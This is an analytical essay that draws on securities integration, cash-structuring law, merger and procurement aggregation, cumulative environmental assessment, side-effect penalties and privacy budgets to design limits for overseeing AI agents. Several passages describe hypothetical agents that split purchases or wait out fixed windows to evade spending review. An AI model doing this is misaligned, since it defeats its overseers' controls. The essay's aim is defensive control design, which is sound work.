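- Are the offerings part of a single plan of financing?
- Do they involve the same class of security?
- Do they take place at about the same time?
- Does the company receive the same type of payment?
- Is the money for the same general purpose?

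The answers had no fixed weights, and the result depended on the facts of each case. In 1982 the SEC adopted a rule for a widely used group of exemptions that automatically treated offerings more than six months apart as separate. Under those exemptions, the five questions then mattered only for offerings closer together.

A new Rule 152 replaced this system in March 2021. A company can now keep its offerings separate if it can show that each one is registered or qualifies for an exemption. It can skip that analysis if more than 30 days pass between the end of one offering and the start of the next. Even then, it can't advertise one offering to the public and then, in another where advertising is forbidden, sell to the people it attracted, unless it already had a substantive relationship with them.

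The main principle of Rule 152 closely resembles step review, since it tests each piece against the rules for that piece. The Consumer Federation of America objected that the original aim of stopping artificial division was "gone under this approach". A committee of the Maryland State Bar Association proposed deciding first whether the offerings were functionally the same, and then whether the combined offering qualified for an exemption. This order was better because a company that has divided an offering competently will pass the SEC's test.

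The SEC's main protection against this is a clause that denies the benefit of Rule 152 to any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even one that technically complies. The SEC first meant the clause to cover only the safe harbors, such as the 30-day gap, but extended it to the whole rule at the Maryland committee's suggestion. So intent still matters even when an issuer meets the bright-line rule, much as it does under the end result test.

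### Factor tests against bright lines

The SEC justified the change by saying that companies need to know how the rules apply to them. Several commenters agreed that the new approach was clearer, and one said companies struggled to tell whether their offerings would count as one under the five factors. The Maryland lawyers, however, knew of no significant problems with the old test. The companies concerned are often small. From 2009 to 2019, the median offering under that group of exemptions raised $1.5 million, and the average number of investors was ten. A business of that size can't easily pay for a long legal opinion on whether two rounds of fundraising should be treated as one offering.

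Lawyers want more bright lines even under the new rule. Jenkins's *Integration* (2025) reports on a letter asking the SEC to put a time limit on the advertising restriction. As the rule is written, a company that sells to one person it solicited a year earlier for a different offering could lose the exemption for the whole new offering. One of the letter's writers called this a trap for the unwary that mainly affects clients too small to use professional intermediaries.

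People can plan around a bright line. One popular exemption allows sales to as many as 35 investors who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. With a 30-day gap between offerings, a company could sell to 35 such investors almost every month, or around 400 a year. The SEC anticipated this and capped the number at 35 across all such offerings in any 90 days, which lowers the total to roughly 140 a year. Under the old six-month gap, a company relying on the bright line alone could reach only about 70. State regulators warned that 30 days could make integration meaningless, and others asked for 90. The SEC replied that information now travels so fast that the effect of an earlier offer fades within a month. That reasonably answers the worry that one offering will stir up demand for the next, but it doesn't address a company that planned all of its offerings together.

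The balance is probably different for AI agents. Waiting 30 days can hurt a company that needs cash, but an agent with no deadline loses almost nothing by waiting 31. If the agent can read the rule, or infer it from which requests succeed, a fixed gap between steps will offer little protection. Unpredictability also does less harm. A company may learn that its offerings count as a single offering only after it has sold the shares, whereas an agent can ask beforehand, and a wrong guess by the reviewer usually just causes a delay.

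Bright-line rules can still be useful if they define when steps must be counted together. The SEC's 30-day rule establishes when offerings are definitely separate, which is what someone dividing a plan wants to know. The 90-day cap counts sales together however the issuer describes them. A company using an AI agent could similarly count all the agent's purchases from one supplier within 90 days together, and let a reviewer include older ones if the facts suggest a single plan. The agent could still learn the 90-day limit, but waiting it out would not guarantee that the reviewer would treat the purchases separately.

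## Adding up small amounts: thresholds and lookback windows

Aggregation means adding up separate steps and comparing the total with a threshold, for example by counting all of an agent's purchases from one supplier over 90 days. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide what to add, how far back to count, which people or accounts to treat as one, and what happens at the threshold, from a note in a file to a refusal. US banks have been adding up their customers' cash transactions since the 1980s, and auditors have published unusually good data on the results.

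### The $10,000 rule

A US bank has to file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and police and tax investigators can search it. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, traces the $10,000 figure to a 1972 regulation. FinCEN could not produce any record of why the Treasury chose that amount.

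In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up smaller transactions as well, because people were splitting large ones to avoid the report. A bank must now treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It must count transactions at all its US branches and cash machines, as well as some armored-car deliveries. It must also look for transactions that share either the person who hands over the cash or the person or business that owns it. If three managers of a restaurant each deposit $4,000 in cash into the restaurant's account at different branches on Tuesday, the bank must report $12,000.

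When a deposit crosses the threshold, the bank still takes the money. It checks some identification and files a form, and nobody has to approve anything. These mild consequences make a low threshold tolerable, but the same threshold would be far more disruptive if the bank had to refuse the deposit.

The one-day window is so short that someone who deposits $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday triggers no report. With a threshold T and a window W, a patient person can move about T in every W indefinitely without triggering a report. Banks treat weekend and holiday deposits as if they had arrived on the next business day, so a $10,000 threshold allows about $2.5 million a year, over about 250 business days. Each bank adds up only its own transactions, so a person with accounts at four banks could deposit about $10 million a year.

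### A separate offence for dividing deposits

Congress had already dealt with patient depositors in another way in 1986, when it made dividing transactions a crime in itself, called structuring. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, now part of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

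*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives a typical example. A customer deposits $9,900 on each of several days. The bank doesn't have to add the deposits together, because they fall on different business days, but the customer has still committed a crime if the aim was to avoid a report. The basic offence has no time window, so only the depositor's purpose distinguishes a criminal from a shopkeeper who happens to take in $9,000 a day.

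In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, as well as that he meant to avoid a report. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully". Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report a cash payment over $10,000, he went to several local banks and bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each. Same-day aggregation could not catch this because he used each bank only once.

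Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring law, according to TIGTA. The government now has to prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and meant to evade that requirement. It doesn't have to prove that the money came from a crime or that the person knew structuring was illegal.

A company could reasonably apply the post-1994 standard to its agents, so that dividing spending to evade review is a violation even if nobody told the agent it was forbidden. But like the end result test in tax law, this standard misses harm that nobody planned, so the company would still have to add up the amounts.

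### Seizing money because of a pattern

Banks must also report suspicious transactions, usually those of $5,000 or more, including any that seem designed to avoid a currency report. GAO found that banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Teams of federal, state and local investigators search these reports for cases to pursue. Until late 2014, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often used them to seize bank accounts. They could get the required warrant by showing probable cause that someone had structured the money, and they relied mainly on the pattern of transactions.

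TIGTA reviewed a random sample of 306 of these cases, drawn from 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In all 431, the IRS had seized assets mainly for structuring, using civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. The auditors dropped five cases that didn't fit the criteria and could not determine where the money came from in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91%), they found a lawful source and no sign of other illegal activity, although the IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. The government kept $17.1 million in the other 231 cases. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and gas stations.

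The 91% is a share of cases, not of money. Some of the owners in those cases probably did divide their deposits to avoid a report, which is a crime even when the cash was earned honestly. We can't infer much from this sample about people who structure in general, because investigators may have seized drug money under other laws. But the seizure program was supposed to disrupt criminal enterprises, and very few of these cases did.

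Investigators generally questioned the owners only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic defense or explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 lawful-source cases pursued the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015.

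Amounts just below a limit therefore justify asking questions, but they are poor proof of wrongdoing. A company should find it much easier than the IRS did to ask first, because delaying an agent's purchase for an hour does far less damage than emptying a restaurant's bank account.

### How much use investigators make of the reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over that decade, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Across the portal and those systems, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023, the most recent full year GAO examined.

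Inflation accounts for part of the volume of reports. Adjusted for inflation, the 1972 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The rule has become much stricter without anyone deciding that it should. A fixed limit on an agent's spending would have the same problem, probably sooner, because companies are giving agents more to do each year.

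The small share of reports that are opened understates their usefulness, because investigators mostly use them as a database, searching for the name of someone they already suspect. Nobody can know in advance which names will matter. GAO estimates from a survey that 96% of the agencies with direct access used the reports and 91% considered them important. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

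Many officials also said that the rule forces criminals to act in ways that are easier to detect by other means. People who know about the $10,000 threshold divide their deposits to stay under it, and a bank may then report them for structuring. If that is right, the threshold can be useful even when nobody opens the reports it generates. But GAO did not measure this effect, so the claim rests on the officials' impression. The effect also depends on banks having another way to notice the divided deposits.

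GAO also criticized the aggregation rule, which bank staff found costly and sometimes unclear. The hardest part is linking transactions by the person who hands over the cash, who may not be a customer. When a stranger deposits $3,000 into a customer's account in the morning, the teller can't know whether the same person will return with $8,000 in the afternoon. Some banks therefore record who makes every cash transaction, and others start at a low amount such as $500. Three large banks read the rule differently and don't collect this information for transactions below $10,000. At one of those banks, a courier could presumably deposit $3,000 for each of four customers without anyone connecting the deposits.

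The opposite mistake is to add too much together. One large bank described reports that covered more than 750 people and businesses. Investigators told GAO that such reports can combine unrelated transactions, making the money hard to trace. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation to simplify and clarify the aggregation rule, and repeated this in a June 2025 letter, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

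Agent designers can at least avoid the teller's problem by recording every step, however small, along with who requested it. A company that doesn't log its agent's $50 purchases can't add them up later.

### Proposals to move the threshold

The general threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, but pressure to raise it was growing. In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026), although a related rule proposal had left them unchanged. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise them and consider how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Considering the length of the relationship would help established businesses, but also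 anyone who opens an account years before misusing it.

The U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a House bill, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. A House committee advanced the bill in January, according to the Office of Rep. Loudermilk's *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). A Senate bill would set the same figure, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). Tripling the threshold would also triple the amount a patient person could deposit at one bank without a report, to about $7.5 million a year.

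FinCEN has meanwhile lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), in force since March, required certain money services businesses to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000. Such businesses in Texas and New Mexico were under such a requirement in September, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). These local rules are being challenged in court. A federal appeals court has upheld an injunction against one cash reporting order, according to The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026).

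### Choosing the window

Suppose a company lets an agent spend $5,000 a week without approval, and the count resets every Monday. The agent can spend $5,000 on Sunday evening and another $5,000 on Monday morning, which is twice the weekly limit within a day. Every fixed window has this weakness, because a period as long as the window can overlap two windows and so allow up to twice the limit.

A sliding window removes the weakness. Before each purchase, the system adds up everything the agent has spent in the previous seven days. On Monday morning that total still includes Sunday's $5,000, so the agent has to ask. The system must store the date and amount of each recent purchase instead of one running total, but software can do this easily.

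A sliding window doesn't stop a patient agent. If the limit is $5,000 in any seven days, the agent can still spend about $260,000 a year. A longer window reduces this total, but if the window is too long, honest agents also reach the limit. The table below keeps the limit at $5,000 and compares a patient agent with an honest one that spends $100 every working day.

| Sliding window | Most a patient agent can spend in a year | What the ordinary agent spends in one window |
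|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,825,000 | $100 |
| 7 days | About $260,000 | $500 |
| 30 days | About $61,000 | Up to $2,200 |
| 90 days | About $20,000 | Up to $6,500 (over the limit) |
| 365 days | $5,000 | About $26,000 (over the limit) |

For this company, a 30-day window is the best of the five. The company could also both lengthen the window and raise the limit, which works surprisingly well because busy and quiet days partly cancel out over a longer period.

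Suppose ordinary spending averages $100 a working day with a standard deviation of $150, and each day's spending is independent of the others. Over a window of n working days, the average total is 100n dollars, but the standard deviation is only 150√n. If the company sets its limit three standard deviations above the average, so that ordinary spending rarely reaches it, the limit is 100n + 450√n. An agent that always spends up to the limit can then average 100 + 450/√n dollars a day. That is $550 with a one-day window, $190 with a 25-day window, and $145 with a 100-day window, which is not far above the ordinary average of $100.

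The drawback is that the limit for 100 days is $14,500, and an agent could spend all of it in one afternoon. The company can avoid this by applying several limits at once, for example $550 in a day, $4,750 in 25 working days and $14,500 in 100. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Real spending tends to come in clusters, such as before a product launch, so the long-window limits would have to be somewhat looser. (False alarms are a harder problem for monitors that judge behavior instead of adding up dollars.)

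### Mergers: which purchases belong together

Competition authorities use much longer windows. A company usually has to notify them before it buys another business above a certain size, so it has a reason to buy the business in pieces. The EU's merger regulation treats deals between the same buyer and seller within two years as a single merger that takes place on the date of the last deal.

For example, suppose a very large company buys three divisions from the same seller over eighteen months, and each division has EU sales of €90 million. Under the regulation's main test, at least two of the businesses involved must each have EU sales above €250 million. No division meets this alone, but together they have sales of €270 million, so the buyer must notify all three purchases once it agrees to the third. The European Commission can then examine the first two deals even though the buyer has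 already completed them. Reviewing all three is better than reviewing only the last one, though undoing a completed purchase is harder than preventing it.

The EU rule counts only deals with the same seller, so it doesn't catch a company that buys dozens of small competitors from different owners. Australia's merger regime, compulsory since January 2026, adds up the sales of all the businesses a buyer acquires over three years if they supply the same or similar goods or services, whoever sold them. Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics with sales of A$300 million buys five clinics in that period, each with sales of A$11 million. The fifth purchase brings the total to A$55 million, above the A$50 million at which a buyer of that size has to notify the regulator.

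If a company adds up only purchases from the same supplier, its agent can buy the same software license from forty suppliers without reaching the limit. Adding up purchases by category would catch this, but somebody has to define the categories, and the agent shouldn't choose which one applies.

### Contracts just below the limit

Public bodies have to advertise contracts above a certain value so that any company can compete for them. An official who wants to give the work to a particular firm can try to split it into contracts that each fall below that threshold. The EU's 2014 procurement directive forbids dividing a purchase if the effect is to avoid its rules, unless there are objective reasons for the division. Unlike the American structuring law, the directive doesn't require proof of anyone's purpose.

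The directive also has a sensible way to value recurring purchases, which lets a public body either add up similar contracts from the previous 12 months or estimate the total for the next 12. The estimate has an advantage over any lookback window because it can trigger review at the first purchase. A company that expects its agent to buy forty items at $450 each could ask for approval of $18,000 at the start.

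Economists can estimate how common manipulation is from the distribution of contract values. Without manipulation, the number of contracts should change smoothly as values rise. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values. They found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, and that these contracts were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. The ownership finding makes an innocent explanation, such as officials trimming their budgets to save paperwork, less convincing.

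A company could run the same test on its agents' action logs. Suppose the agents may spend up to $500 without asking, and the rest of the distribution suggests that about 35 purchases should fall between $450 and $500. If there are 120, something is probably pushing about 85 of them into that range. The test can't identify which 85, and it can't distinguish an agent that splits large purchases from one that haggles prices down to $499. It would also miss an agent that splits everything into $200 purchases, because those wouldn't pile up near the limit.

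## Measuring cumulative effects

Two steps can be separate projects and still do serious harm together. In 2025 the Irish High Court heard a challenge to a council's traffic changes on a street in Malahide, near Dublin. According to the Courts Service of Ireland's *EU Relevant Case Summaries*, the judge found no project splitting, because the street scheme was functionally independent of the council's other plans. But officials still have to consider the cumulative effects of separate projects, even when they are of different kinds.

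The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose one agent moves a company's archive to cheap storage, from which only the supplier's engineers can restore it. Another agent, working for a different team, then cancels the supplier's support contract because nobody has used it for a year. Almost none of the legal tests would treat the two steps as a single action, because neither depends on the other and nobody planned the combination. But the company can no longer restore its data. A reviewer can catch this only by taking the archive's move into account when assessing the cancellation.

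### The steps of an assessment

The US regulations of 1978 defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency" or person takes them. Under this definition, an agency reviewing a pipeline has to count the forest that a timber company has cleared nearby, even if the agency has no power over timber.

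Paterson (2026) recounts in *After Cumulative Effects* that the Council on Environmental Quality dropped this definition in 2020, restored it under President Biden, and withdrew it again in 2025 with the rest of its regulations. Paterson also argues that *Seven County* gives agencies a new form of segmentation, because they can leave out an effect on the grounds that they don't regulate its cause, without physically dividing the project.

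The evidence in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), a Supreme Court of British Columbia case about oil, gas and logging permits, contains most of an assessment for one caribou herd. An assessor first chooses what to protect, here the herd, and then sets limits in space and time. The herd's range is a better boundary than the edge of one company's site. The period has to be long, because experts' estimates of how long a logged area takes to become good habitat again range from 60 to 140 years.

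The assessor then chooses a baseline, here a landscape without industry, and lists every road, well and clearing, whoever made it. A full assessment would also include those that officials expect. To combine their effects, a computer draws a line 250 metres outside each one and adds up the enclosed land. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 put the total at roughly 79% to 93% of the herd's range within the area in dispute. Finally, the assessor compares the total with a limit. Canada's environment department sets the limit at 35%, which gives a herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself.

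This way of combining effects is useful because it makes the cumulative effect of a step depend on what is already there, as with the backups. A new road beside an old one adds little to the total because most of the land around it is already inside a line, while the same road through untouched forest adds a lot.

The choice of boundary can greatly change the result. The province said that only 11% of the core of the disputed area had been logged in 40 years, or about 200,000 of 1.8 million hectares. But that total included lakes, rivers, wetlands and mountain tops, where logging was impossible. The other side's lawyers counted only harvestable forest in one heavily logged part of the core and calculated 39%. The judge called the 11% a gross underestimate and concluded that logging, roads and oil and gas works had probably affected between 50% and 75% of the land. The figures don't all cover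 the same area, so what counts as forest explains only part of the gap. An agent's report could mislead in the same way if it gave the deletion of twelve files from an archive of 12,000 as 0.1% of the files, when those twelve were all the backups of the customer database.

### The shifting baseline

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem of shifting baselines in 1995. Each generation of scientists in his field tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. Stocks could therefore shrink for a century without any generation noticing the full decline.

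Environmental assessments can repeat this mistake every few years. Suppose officials consider a loss of less than 10% of a forest insignificant, and each of twenty projects clears 5% of the forest left when it begins. Each assessment correctly reports a 5% loss, but after the twentieth project only about 36% of the original forest remains (0.95^20).

The remedy is to measure from a fixed baseline. One of the studies in *Yahey* compared the forest in 2019 with the forest expected under natural conditions. In the most heavily logged district, only 9% of the forest was more than 140 years old, compared with an expected 17% to 33%. None was older than 250 years, compared with an expected 6% to 12%. Using the forest of ten years earlier as the baseline would have shown a much smaller change.

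Someone has to estimate the natural baseline, and a range of 17% to 33% leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The baseline also isn't a target, since nobody was proposing to remove every road from northeastern British Columbia.

A company overseeing an agent can save a full record of its systems on the day the agent starts work and use it as a baseline for measuring later changes. After a year of approved changes, the comparison will be full of differences that nobody minds, and the company will want to reset the baseline. Each reset makes any earlier damage part of the new baseline, so a person should review the total change before approving one.

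### Many permits and one treaty

The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community of about 550 people in northeastern British Columbia. In 1900 their ancestors joined Treaty 8, which protects their right to hunt, fish and trap but lets the government "take up" land for settlement, mining, logging and other purposes. Over several decades the province permitted wells, pipelines, roads and logging across their territory. Blueberry argued that the permits together had broken the treaty, even though no single permit had.

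*Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) describes *Yahey* as the first case in which a court held that the cumulative effects of multiple projects could infringe a treaty. Earlier treaty rights cases had dealt with single permits or particular laws.

The main evidence was a map showing that, by September 2018, 85% of the area Blueberry claimed was within 250 metres of a road, well, clearing or other human disturbance, and 91% was within 500 metres. In an earlier atlas, with data up to January 2016, these figures were 73% and 84%. The newer data covered more kinds of disturbance, such as trails and campsites, so the increase isn't a measure of how much was built between the two dates.

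The province didn't deny the extensive development, but it argued that being close to a disturbance is not the same as being harmed by it. People can still hunt in a clearing, for instance. This criticism of the map is fair, and an expert called by Blueberry agreed that effects reach different distances. Dust may settle on berries 30 metres away and noise may carry 50 metres, while predators that use a new path into the forest travel much further. The 85% figure therefore measures how much land could be affected, not how badly. The judge accepted the method partly because government studies used the same distances, and also relied on evidence about wildlife and testimony from Blueberry's members.

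The judge rejected the province's further argument that it would break the treaty only if it took up so much land that no meaningful rights remained. She ruled that the province had breached the treaty by allowing development on this scale without assessing its cumulative effects, and that too little suitable land was left for Blueberry to exercise its rights meaningfully. She also found that the province had known about Blueberry's concerns for at least a decade.

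It did so little partly because no official was responsible for looking at the total effect and deciding whether the next well would exceed a limit. One official approved a block of logging and another approved a well. In 2011 the Forest Practices Board, which monitors forestry in the province, reported that methods for measuring cumulative effects existed but that "there is no decision maker in the context of cumulative effects". A former vice-chair of the board testified that the calculation itself was quite simple.

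In 2016 the province approved a framework for assessing cumulative effects on forests, water, grizzly bears and moose. It had promised these first assessments by autumn 2015, but by the summer of 2020 it had finished only the one for grizzly bears, and a senior forester found it hard to work out what that assessment meant for logging. The official who had managed the framework also told a lawyer that it had not established thresholds for acceptable change by 2014 and "never does."

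### A cap on new disturbance

The judge barred the province from authorizing further breaches but suspended that order for six months so the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal. In January 2023 both sides signed an agreement that protects more than 650,000 hectares from resource development and limits how much new land the oil and gas industry can disturb elsewhere. It also includes a $200 million fund to restore damaged land, according to Fasken's *BC agreement with Blueberry River and other nations reopen land to development* (2023).

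The limit on new land disturbance is 750 hectares a year. The BC Energy Regulator's *BRFN IA Industry Technical Workshop* lists 200 hectares for each of two sensitive areas and 350 for the rest, so companies can't use all 750 in one area. The regulator counts land toward the limit when it issues a permit, even if the company hasn't started building. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023), the regulator may not approve any new disturbance that would exceed the limit.

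Half of the allowance goes to companies that hold at least 2% of the drilling rights in the area, in proportion to their holdings. The regulator distributes the other half at its discretion, considering factors such as how far a plan reuses already disturbed land. BOE Report (2023) notes that there is no limit on production or activity on such land. Companies therefore have a reason to put new wells on old sites, as the negotiators presumably intended.

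The regulator also considers how much a company has already spent on infrastructure connected with its plan. This may avoid waste, but it rewards a company for building the first part early, as the storage agent did when it switched suppliers.

The cap has since come under pressure. In May 2024, the province and Blueberry's chief approved the Gundy Plan, which covers about 53,000 hectares (Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues, 2024, *Blueberry River First Nations files claim against B.C. for the Gundy Plan*). According to the claim, the plan removed the caps in parts of both sensitive areas, and the chief agreed in private meetings without the elected council. Blueberry sued, arguing that the province couldn't lift the caps without amending the agreement. The Government of British Columbia (2024) presented the plan as a three-year pilot with its own limits on additional development. In March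 2025, Blueberry's council itself exempted six permits held by the energy company PETRONAS from the cap.

Exemptions from a cap can recreate the problem of splitting. Each may be sensible on its own, but if a company reviews them separately and nobody adds them up, it can exceed the cap in small steps. A company with a spending limit for its agents should record how much each exemption adds to the total and review the exemptions together.

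### How well officials do this in practice

British Columbia's record is not unusual for Canada. Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, concluded that the practice had fallen so far short of its promise that continuing it unchanged was doing more damage than good. Nine years later, British Columbia's auditor general found much the same, reporting that the forests ministry was not effectively considering cumulative effects in its decisions and had few thresholds in place.

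Assessments of cumulative effects often leave out relevant projects. In the English case of Caffyn v. Shropshire (2025), a council had approved a farm building for 200,000 chickens, which would produce 3,600 tonnes of manure a year. When the council considered the combined effect of the farm and other projects on protected habitats, it counted only projects waiting for planning permission and left out those waiting for an environmental permit, which a different public body issues.

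The judge ruled that this was unlawful. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Administrative Court Reaffirms Environmental Assessment Duties Post-Finch* (2025), he warned that "each project may – if viewed in isolation – be assessed as benign and granted consent", even though their effects on the environment combine. The council couldn't rely on the other body to deal properly with that body's own projects, because its review might not cover the combined effects. The court in *Seven County* took the opposite approach.

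The council also lost on what would happen to the manure. A condition of the permission required the manure to go to a treatment plant, where microbes would turn it into gas and a liquid fertilizer called digestate, which farmers would spread on their fields. The council had some information about digestate but had never assessed its effects, and the judge held that information alone was not enough. If the council could assess the effects of spreading raw manure on unidentified fields, he saw no reason why it couldn't do the same for digestate, at least in general terms.

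A cumulative assessment has to limit which other activities it counts. In the High Court of Ireland's *Friends of Killymooney Lough v an Coimisiún Pleanála and Others* (2025), a local group challenged permission for a Tesco shop in Cavan with 297 parking spaces, a drive-through café and a petrol station. An inspector had calculated the extra traffic emissions and found them minimal. The group argued that the assessment should have covered the combined emissions of all vehicles from all projects in the country. The judge rejected this as an "impossibly onerous and unworkable obligation".

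The judge was right that a shop's developer shouldn't have to do this. But minimal emissions from thousands of shops still add up, and the ruling doesn't make anyone responsible for the total. Governments already estimate national transport emissions every year, so calculating a total is feasible. The task becomes unworkable if every applicant has to produce that total and then work out what a single shop contributes to climate change. Accogli (2026) describes a similar division in an earlier Irish case, where the court required the developer to quantify a project's own emissions but considered evaluating the wider effects on the climate infeasible. It would be more practical for one public body to keep the total and give each project a share, much as British Columbia's regulator does with hectares.

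Without such a body, the people affected may have no way to object. In June 2026, Alberta's Court of Appeal dismissed a First Nation's attempt to challenge a 1.08-hectare oilfield waste site about 8 km from its largest reserve. The regulator had refused to hear the challenge because the evidence was too general to show that members exercised their rights near that site (Ignasiak, McDonough and Lazurko, 2026, *No Standing Without Specifics*). Requiring site-specific evidence is reasonable for one facility, but if all the facilities are that small, it may be impossible to show that any one of them does the harm.

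### Penalties for an agent's side effects

Between about 2018 and 2020, AI researchers tried to train agents to avoid side effects in general. They worked mainly with simple agents in small simulated worlds, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changed the world more than it needed to, so that the programmer wouldn't have to list every side effect to avoid, such as breaking a vase.

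Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how much the agent has reduced its ability to reach possible states of the world. For each state, R is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can reach it. The penalty is the average, over all states, of max(0, R from the baseline − R from the current state). If the agent breaks a vase, the penalty is large because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. If it only moves the vase, the penalty is close to zero because it can move the vase back.

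Attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of extra goals, which can be random. The penalty is the average change across those goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring abilities that its task doesn't require.

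Both methods need a baseline, and the researchers considered two main options. The inaction baseline compares the current world with an estimate of what it would be like if the agent had never done anything. Because the starting point is fixed, the comparison captures everything the agent has done so far. But it can make the agent undo its own good work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty counts any difference from the baseline, it counts the unbroken vase, so after collecting its reward the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. The estimate also becomes guesswork over time, because it is hard to say what a company would look like if an agent had done nothing for a year.

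The stepwise baseline compares the latest action only with skipping it, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. However, once the agent has broken a vase, the vase is missing from both sides of every later comparison, which is the shifting baseline problem again. The agent also has no reason to stop damage it has set in motion. If it opens a door to leave the house and the wind is about to knock over a vase, it gains nothing by closing the door. A simple version of this baseline also misses delayed harm, such as a deletion scheduled for next week, unless the comparison includes what would happen if the agent then stopped acting.

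The shifting baseline is less damaging here than in environmental reviews, because the agent incurs a penalty at every step and the penalties add up. But the penalties do not cap the total effect. If one $450 purchase is worth more to the agent than its penalty, so are the other thirty-nine. Neither baseline covers cumulative effects in the sense of the 1978 regulations, because both compare the world with and without one agent's actions, leaving whatever other agents and people have done as part of the background.

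Later work fixed some of these problems. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world, and found that a single random extra goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects and still complete its task. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, and adjusted the baseline so that the agent had no reason to interfere with other people's changes. Developers of agents built on language models mostly rely instead on what the models have already learned about what people dislike, such as broken vases and deleted databases, along with permissions and reviewers. They still need a baseline, since a reviewer also has to compare each step with something.

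### Adding up losses of privacy

Data privacy research has an exact rule for adding up small harms. Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about its patients but never reveals anyone's record. A researcher asks how many patients have diabetes, and then how many patients other than Ms. Jones have diabetes. Each answer is harmless on its own, but the difference between them shows whether Ms. Jones has diabetes.

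Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It measures the remaining risk with a number, ε (epsilon). If two databases are identical except for one person's record, an answer has a privacy loss of at most ε when no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. With ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so a single answer reveals very little about whether Ms. Jones has diabetes.

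The losses add up in a way that mathematicians have proved. After k answers, each with a loss of at most ε, the total is at most kε. For 100 queries at 0.1 each, this basic bound is 10. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved a better bound for long series of queries:

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ is, roughly, the probability that the true loss is higher than the bound. With δ set to one in a million, the first part is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, totalling about 6.3. Because ε is an exponent, lowering the bound from 10 to 6.3 reduces e^ε from about 22,000 to about 550. The bound grows mostly with the square root of k because the noise sometimes points towards the truth about Ms. Jones and sometimes away from it, so the losses partly cancel. For fewer than about 35 such queries, the basic bound is lower.

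Both bounds hold even if the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The hospital sets a limit on the total privacy loss, called a privacy budget, subtracts each answer's loss from it, and stops answering when the budget runs out. It doesn't have to guess what the researcher is trying to find out or which questions belong to one plan. The budget has to cover everyone who might share their answers. If ten researchers each have a budget of 1 and share their answers, the loss can reach 10.

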